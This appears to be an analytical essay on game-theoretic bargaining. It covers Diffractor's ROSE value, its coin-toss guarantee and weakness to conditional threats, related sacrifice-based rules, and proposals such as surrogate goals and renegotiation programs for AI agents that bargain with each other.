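Diffractor also states that every ROSE point is at least as good for both players as the *random-dictator point*, and the proof is short. The random-dictator point is the pair of average payoffs Alice and Bob get if they toss a coin and the winner picks their favourite outcome among those the loser would still accept.

Let Alice's favourite acceptable outcome be (a₁, b₂) and Bob's be (b₁, a₂). A ROSE point (x, y) has the largest weighted sum available, so Bob's favourite cannot have a larger one:

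w₁b₁ + w₂a₂ ≤ w₁x + w₂y, or w₂(a₂ − y) ≤ w₁(x − b₁).

By the ROSE condition, the left side of the second inequality equals w₁(a₁ − x). Dividing by w₁ gives a₁ − x ≤ x − b₁, so x is at least (a₁ + b₁)/2, which is what Alice expects from the coin toss. The same argument applies to Bob with the roles reversed.

With both disagreement payoffs at 0, the coin toss in the barter game gives expected payoffs of (5, 7), which is the ROSE point. The Nash solution gives Bob only 5, so he would rather toss the coin.

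This seems to contradict Rachmilevitch's *Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (2014). According to its abstract, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both beat a random dictatorship. The two claims differ in what they assume the loser gets. The usual benchmark, given in Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, is the average of a player's best payoff and their disagreement payoff. It gives the loser only the disagreement payoff, although in this game Alice's favourite plan gives Bob 4. Nash's rule meets this weaker benchmark, which is (5, 5) here, and Joel Sobel proved in 1981 that it does so in barter games in general.

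Hervé Moulin showed that Nash's rule is the only one that both meets this benchmark and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. ROSE points also meet the benchmark, so they must violate independence. If every outcome worth more than 7 to Bob is removed from the barter game, the ROSE point moves from (5, 7) to (7.5, 5.5), so losing his extreme options leaves Bob worse off.

Diffractor also derives a practical test from the guarantee, which is to reject any compromise that is worse for either side than the coin toss. Another advantage of the coin toss is that neither side gains by lying about its favourite outcome.

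### Several ROSE points

A two-player barter game always has a ROSE point. Alice's shortfall in coins is larger than Bob's at his end of the frontier and smaller at hers, so the two shortfalls are equal somewhere in between. They can be equal at more than one point because prices change along the frontier. As Alice's payoff rises, her shortfall in utility shrinks, but on a curved frontier the price of her utility rises, so her shortfall in coins can grow again.

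Suppose the players can choose among three plans worth (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0), or any lottery between them. The weights are 2 and 3 on the frontier between (0, 10) and (6, 6), and 3 and 2 between (6, 6) and (10, 0). At the corner (6, 6), any ratio between these two is allowed. The ROSE condition then has three solutions: (5, 6.67), (6, 6) and (6.67, 5). The players could therefore disagree about which one to choose, even though the game is symmetric and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both (6, 6).

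Diffractor suggested that the players bargain again, this time over which ROSE point to use. If that round also has several ROSE points, the players hold another, and each round starts from a better fallback than the last. John Harsanyi had already proposed a second round for his own solution. Diffractor expected the rounds to converge quickly but had not proved it, and was not sure what the fallback should be.

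For two players, the coin-toss guarantee can be used to prove that the range in dispute shrinks by at least half each round, if each round's fallback gives both players their worst ROSE payoff from the previous round. Alice's best acceptable payoff is then her best ROSE payoff from the previous round, so every new ROSE point gives her at least the average of her best and worst payoffs from that previous round. In the example, Alice's worst payoff rises from 5 to 5.83 and then to 5.97, approaching 6.

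This also answers a commenter who suspected that all the original points might survive every round, because the two extreme points always drop out. It does less to answer another commenter, who objected that the players never quite reach the frontier and that one obstinate player could threaten to destroy everything over the small gain that remained. Diffractor replied that the players could stop after about ten rounds and lose almost nothing, and that they could refuse unfair demands in a way that leaves the obstinate player no better off. The commenter asked how that would work if nobody could leave the game, and did not get a worked-out answer. Players who accept the procedure could calculate where it ends and go straight there, but a player who prefers one of the original points has no obvious reason to accept it. With three or more players, it has not even been proved that the procedure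 converges.

### Measuring what each side gives up

The idea of comparing players' sacrifices is older than the ROSE value. Nalebuff, in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, describes how his company negotiated over a $5 million saving with a partner 2,000 times its size. The partner asked for 80%, arguing that money mattered less to it, so it needed a larger share to benefit equally. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little, the partner could easily give up 80%.

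Nalebuff then applies Nash's axioms to sacrifices. In his example, Bea wants a whole serving of broccoli and Abe wants only two-thirds of one. Nash's usual rule gives them half each. The sacrifice version gives Abe a third and Bea two-thirds, so that each gets a third of a serving less than they wanted. This division is also the ROSE point.

But Nalebuff rejects this solution. The argument for it makes the two positions look symmetric by adding outcomes that Abe would refuse because he would do better with no deal. Without that step, Nalebuff's axioms favour the player who is offering more. In the barter game with both disagreement payoffs at 0, they would give Alice between 6.25 and 10, since her favourite plan gives Bob 4 and his gives her nothing. The ROSE point gives her only 5. Whether those 4 units should count in her favour depends on why Bob would get 0 without a deal. If that is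 simply his situation, she is offering him something valuable, but if she caused it, counting them would reward the kind of threat that Diffractor wants to discourage.

Youngsub Chun's *equal-loss principle* (1988) also measures losses from the players' best payoffs, but equalises them in plain utility. This only makes sense if the players' units are comparable, so *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) groups it with the rules that treat utility as willingness to pay. ROSE points don't require comparable units because the weights adjust when a player changes units. *A note on the equal-loss principle for bargaining problems* (Herrero Blanco and Marco Gil, 1992) points out that the equal-loss solution can also leave a player worse off than having no deal. This cannot happen at a ROSE point, since even the coin toss is at least as good as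 disagreement for both players.

Another version always has exactly one solution. *An Equal Sacrifice Solution to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Ritz, 1985) plots the possible outcomes as a region on a graph and picks the frontier point at which both players give up equal areas of that region. But this point always depends on the disagreement point. In the barter game, the solution is (7, 5.8) when Bob's disagreement payoff is 0 and about (5.71, 6.57) when it is 3, so Alice would still gain by making disagreement worse for him.

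*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models how such rules affect the incentive to arm. Two parties claim the same land, and each divides its labour between production and weapons, which improve its chances in a fight. They then divide the land by a rule both knew in advance. If the parties are identical, each gets half the land under any of the rules, so the labour put into weapons is wasted. They arm most if they split equally what they gain by not fighting, less under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and least if they make equal sacrifices. In simulations with unequal parties, equal sacrifice remained the best rule for both unless the parties were very different or the land mattered little.

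The parties still buy some weapons under equal sacrifice, because being better armed lowers the maximum the other side can demand. Anbarci and colleagues did not study ROSE points, but ROSE points leave the same incentive in place, as the barter game shows when Bob's disagreement payoff starts at 6.

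## Conditional threats, and the debate since 2022

The ROSE value also leaves players a reason to arm when they can pay each other. Diffractor's proof of threat resistance covers only unconditional threats. As Diffractor pointed out at the end of the fourth post, a player still gains by making a *conditional threat*, which harms the victim only after certain replies. The small game below is an example, with Alice's payoff listed first.

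| Bob's choice | Alice waits | Alice spoils |
|---|---|---|
| X | (0, 10) | (0, −90) |
| Y | (6, 2) | (6, 2) |

Suppose at first that Alice can only wait. The largest total is 10, and Bob can get all of it by choosing X, so Alice's extractable surplus S₁ is 0. Bob's surplus S₂ is 10, and the ROSE value is (0, 10).

Now let Alice also be able to spoil X, which costs Bob 100 if he picks it. Once she has committed to spoiling, his best selfish reply is Y, which is worth 2 to him and 8 to the pair, so S₁ rises to 8 − 2 = 6. S₂ stays at 10, because if Bob commits to X first, Alice gets 0 whether she spoils it or not. The largest joint payoff is still 10, so the values are

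Alice: 10/2 + (6 − 10)/2 = 3

Bob: 10/2 + (10 − 6)/2 = 7

Alice and Bob carry out X unspoiled, and Bob pays her 3. If a device for spoiling X costs Alice less than 3 to build, she gains by building it.

Spoiling X lowers Bob's best selfish payoff by 8 but the best total by only 2. Unlike the effect of the unconditional button, these changes do not cancel out in the subtraction, so Alice can extract the difference.

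She gains no more by spoiling X by 1,000 than by 100, because Bob switches to Y in either case and avoids the damage. Damage of 8 is enough. If she could do only 5, X would still be worth 5 to him, S₁ would be 3 and her value would be 1.5. Damage beyond 8 only lets her threaten with a smaller probability. At 100, for example, an 8% chance of spoiling X is as effective as certainty.

Alice cannot get more than 6, her own highest payoff, whatever move she commits to. The largest total is at most her largest payoff plus Bob's, so subtracting Bob's largest payoff leaves at most hers. A move that only hurts Bob also leaves S₂ unchanged, so it helps her only when she has the initiative, which is half the time. The cap on each player's value, which Diffractor had found hard to interpret, thus also limits the damage from conditional threats.

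If both players perfected such threats, each would get their own highest payoff whenever they had the initiative. Diffractor notes that this is close to tossing a coin to decide who gets their way. In the spoiling game, the coin toss gives (3, 6). The ROSE value gives Bob 1 more, because when Alice has the initiative he keeps the 2 that the pair gains by switching from Y to X.

The CoCo value of the spoiling game is (7, 3). In the hypothetical contest, Alice spoils X, Bob retreats to Y, and Alice leads by 4. Spoiling by 1,000 would not change this result either, because Bob can avoid the damage. If Alice could destroy 100 of Bob's utility whatever he did, the CoCo value would be (50, −40) and the ROSE value would return to (0, 10). The ROSE value's advantage is much smaller for threats that the victim can avoid by obeying.

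### Protecting gold and selling bread

Some readers of the fourth post saw nothing wrong with this. One commenter argued that a player who finds a move that makes her $10 better off should gain $10, and that it is reasonable to pay her not to make it. The commenter gave the example of a householder who can defend her gold against a burglar. Her defence makes stealing much worse for him, but it would be odd to praise him for resisting her threat and robbing her anyway.

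The spoiling game's payoffs fit this story if the gold is worth 6 to Alice and 10 to Bob. Under X he takes it, and under Y he leaves it and earns 2 elsewhere. If she can injure him but loses the gold regardless, she still gets 3. If defending the house also saves the gold, her payoff when he tries to take it rises from 0 to 6. Bob must then match that 6 even when he has the initiative, so S₂ falls to 4 and the ROSE value becomes (6, 4). He takes the gold and pays her everything she could have made from it, which is the outcome the commenter describes and finds fair.

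So the ROSE value gives Alice twice as much for protecting the gold as for just hurting the burglar. But it depends only on the payoffs. A householder who can only injure a burglar may have the same payoff table as an extortionist who never owned any gold, and any rule based only on payoffs must then treat the two alike.

Bonuses cause a similar problem. Suppose Alice cannot spoil X but can give Bob 100, without lowering her own payoff, if he chooses Y. Y is then worth 102 to him and 108 to the pair, and S₁ is again 6. For a given move by Alice, her surplus depends only on the differences between Bob's replies, so a penalty on X and an equal bonus on Y affect it equally.

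In a later LessWrong discussion, one commenter proposed another test, that you have made a promise and not a threat if carrying it out leaves you no worse off than never having made it. This gives the right answer for a bank that repossesses a house after missed payments, since repossession is in the bank's interest. But it would also mean that Alice makes no threat in the spoiling game, since spoiling leaves her no worse off, and neither does anyone who can press a button to hurt others at no loss to themselves. The reply to this comment added a second condition, that nobody has reshaped the agent's preferences in order to extract a concession. Whether that condition holds depends on the agent's history, which is not part of a payoff table.

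A second commenter on the fourth post described a seller who seems to deserve more than the ROSE value gives him. Bob the baker has made a loaf and can give it to Alice or throw it away. His highest payoff is 0, so she only has to pay him a cent. If he had phoned her before baking to say that the ingredients cost $1, she would have had to agree to $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want bread, she could promise to pay $1.01 whether or not she wants it, or $2.02 only on the days when she does. But on those days, once the loaf is baked, she would rather pay a cent.

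If Bob, a baker, refuses to sell Alice a finished loaf for a cent, his refusal looks like a threat, because he gains nothing by throwing the loaf away. But a baker who always accepted a cent would soon stop baking. A defender of the ROSE value can reply that the game should start before Bob buys the flour. Bob then recovers his costs but still makes only a cent of profit, and this works only if Alice keeps a promise she would later prefer to break.

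### A successor and a question about norms

In a comment under the fourth post, Diffractor reported a possible replacement that would resist threats far more strongly than the ROSE value, but it turned out to have the same weakness. Diffractor then edited the comment to announce a second, less contrived candidate that provably avoids the problem with conditional threats, though much work remained.

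No published version of this rule seems to exist. Diffractor's later posts, up to the end of 2024, are about other subjects, including robust optimisation and a version of updateless decision theory. Without a statement of the rule, nobody else can check the proof or see what the rule gives up.

In the two versions of the gold story, such a rule might give (0, 10) when Alice can only hurt Bob and still give (6, 4) when she can save the gold. In the second case she can guarantee herself 6 by defending the gold, so any rule that respects maximin payoffs must give her at least that much. The difficulty is finding a general rule that treats both cases this way and keeps the ROSE value's other properties.

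LessWrong users also disagreed about what the ROSE value is for when they reviewed older posts. One reviewer had come to the post while trying to work out why decision theory matters for aligning AI with human aims. Another commenter saw almost no connection. In that commenter's view, the post is about what norm a community could adopt so that its members have no perverse incentives, and which division stands out enough for two agents to both choose it if they have to bargain without having discussed a norm.

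The reviewer mostly agreed, and said the interest lay in *values handshakes*, in which agents that might otherwise fight agree to pursue a weighted mixture of their goals. The usual suggestion is to base the weights on each side's chance of winning a war, but a small advantage in power can mean a large advantage in those chances, and the reviewer hoped that a rule like ROSE might do better. LessWrong's page on *Values handshakes* lists the ROSE post among its readings.

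I would not draw the line quite so sharply, given the example of the baker's customer. The formula can serve as a norm without any decision theory, but whether Alice pays $2.02 for a loaf she could now have for a cent depends on how she makes decisions.

A norm also has to be well known before strangers can coordinate on it, and few people have taken up the ROSE value. Direct uses are hard to find outside the LessWrong discussion. The reviewer mentions one reference, in the work of the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake.

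Nash's solution has gained another argument in its favour. Rachmilevitch's *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) divides bargaining solutions into parts, much as Kalai and Kalai divide a game into cooperation and competition. It derives an axiom from this division and proves that, among rules that do not depend on the units used to measure each player's utility, only Nash's solution satisfies it.

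ROSE points do not depend on the units either, but any unit-independent rule that always selects one of them differs from Nash's solution in games such as the barter game, and so must violate the new axiom. A defender could answer that this is a weak objection, because the axiom is modelled on the CoCo value, which the rule is designed to replace. But for strangers looking for an obvious rule to coordinate on, the result is one more reason to expect the other side to choose Nash's solution.

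### Giving in some of the time

If the two sides have different norms, each needs a way to respond to demands it considers unfair. A 2024 LessWrong post extends Yudkowsky's acceptance rule from unfair offers to threats in general.

The post's example is a game of Chicken in which the fair payoff is 2, a driver who goes straight gets 5 if the other swerves, and a crash costs 100. Against a driver committed to going straight, you swerve about 97% of the time, so that driver averages slightly less than 2 and you crash 3% of the time instead of always. If you know nothing about the other player's payoffs, the post advises never giving in.

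A player who follows the rule loses little in Chicken, because a crash is so bad for the driver who makes the threat that the other driver rarely has to refuse. The losses are much larger in the spoiling game. Suppose Bob considers 3 a fair payoff for Alice, and she commits to spoiling X in order to get 6 from Y. Refusing her only reduces her payoff to 0, so he has to refuse slightly more than half the time, and each refusal leaves him with −90. If he considers 0 fair, he can never give in. He avoids these losses only if his policy deters her from making the commitment.

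The 2024 post assumes that players can work out what is fair, and they could use the ROSE value to do so. But Bob would then concede 3 to Alice because she built the device. To give her no reason to build it, he would have to calculate the fair division as if the device did not exist, which again requires a way to tell threats from legitimate moves.

Commenters also questioned whether a policy of resistance would deter anyone. A driver swerves for a boulder, so an agent may gain by making itself as unresponsive as one. The post's defence is to swerve for natural boulders but not for those somebody created to exploit drivers who swerve. Another commenter replied that the target and the threatener are in the same position, since each wants a policy of not yielding that would make it pointless for the other to threaten or resist. Cooperation among potential targets might give them the advantage,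 but other asymmetries could favour the threateners.

### Making failure less costly

*Safe Pareto improvements* allow for the possibility that none of this works and talks sometimes fail. They change how agents bargain so that, whatever strategies the agents would have used, everyone does at least as well as they would have without the change, and someone may do better. The agents do not have to agree first on what is fair.

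A *surrogate goal* is one example. Before meeting Alice, Bob appoints an AI system to bargain for him and trains it to care as much about a number on a screen as about his money. Alice can now threaten to lower the number by 100 rather than to spoil X. The system concedes exactly as often as Bob would have, so she earns as much as before. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, the number falls and Bob keeps his 10.

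This works only if Alice believes that the system really cares about the number. If it conceded less readily because nothing real was at stake, she would go back to threatening X. The new threat must also be no harder for her to make than the old one.

A surrogate goal reduces the harm that threats do without changing the reward for making them. The ROSE value reduces that reward but offers no protection against a player who ignores it. Players could use both, bargaining by ROSE values and keeping surrogate goals in case the bargaining broke down.

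The main tool for such improvements is the ability to make credible commitments. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of AI systems that deploy subagents bound to instructions others can audit. An agent could then commit to cooperating if and only if the other had made the same commitment. The same ability could also make conflict worse by letting both sides lock in incompatible demands.

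*Renegotiation programs* are meant for that case. Each agent's program first makes its ordinary demand. If the demands clash, the programs look for an outcome that both agents prefer to fighting. A program renegotiates only if the other side made the demand it would have made without this option, so an agent that raises its demand to exploit renegotiation loses the chance to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk result mentioned earlier is that agents have individual reasons to use such programs, under certain assumptions about their beliefs.

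### Bargaining without a shared rule

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes the setting in which these commitments would operate. Two AI agents interact in two phases. In the second, they report their demands and what they will do if talks fail, then either divide the resource or carry out their fallbacks. Each agent follows a program that can take the other's into account. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually yield, and otherwise accept no less than half.

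Much of the strategy lies in the first phase, before each agent knows which program the other has chosen. At any moment an agent can commit to restricting its future program, open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments, or spend the time preparing. Alice might close her channel to show Bob that an early, greedy commitment would not influence her. This is risky because Bob might do the same.

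The model leaves out private information, bluffing and interactions among more than two agents. It does not require the agents to commit at the same time, follow any particular decision theory, reach a Nash equilibrium or share a bargaining solution such as ROSE.

A follow-up post explains why agents able to make such flexible commitments could still clash. If Bob waits to see Alice's program and adjusts to it, she has a reason to write one that demands more from anyone who looks first. If he commits to lowering his demand whenever the two conflict, she has the same reason to demand more from programs that do so. Bob may therefore prefer to commit without looking and accept some risk of conflict. If both agents have this incentive to stay uninformed, we have little reason to expect each to choose the best reply to what the other actually does.

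In the spoiling game, suppose Bob's program insists on his ROSE value and Alice's on her CoCo value. Each demands 7, but there are only 10 to divide, so the talks fail even though both programs use a recognised rule and neither asks for everything.

One possible defence is that capable agents will reason alike and arrive at the same rule. Diffractor expresses a similar hope in remarking that aliens would probably find the same neutral points. In comments on LessWrong, DiGiovanni objects that asymmetric games have several outcomes that look fair. In the barter game, for example, the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the ROSE point are all different, and some games have several ROSE points. Alice could be sure that a fair demand from her means a fair demand from Bob only if their ways of deciding were very closely linked. Following the same decision theory is not enough, because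 they may still model the situation differently or have different evidence.

A more modest defence is that developers could agree on the ROSE value before their systems meet. DiGiovanni's examples of partial commitments include writing strong, auditable norms of impartiality into a model specification, a document that sets out how an AI system should behave. The ROSE value could be such a norm, at least for two players who can pay each other. The developers would still have to choose it over Nash's rule, and a developer whose system had the better threats would have a reason to hold out for the CoCo value.
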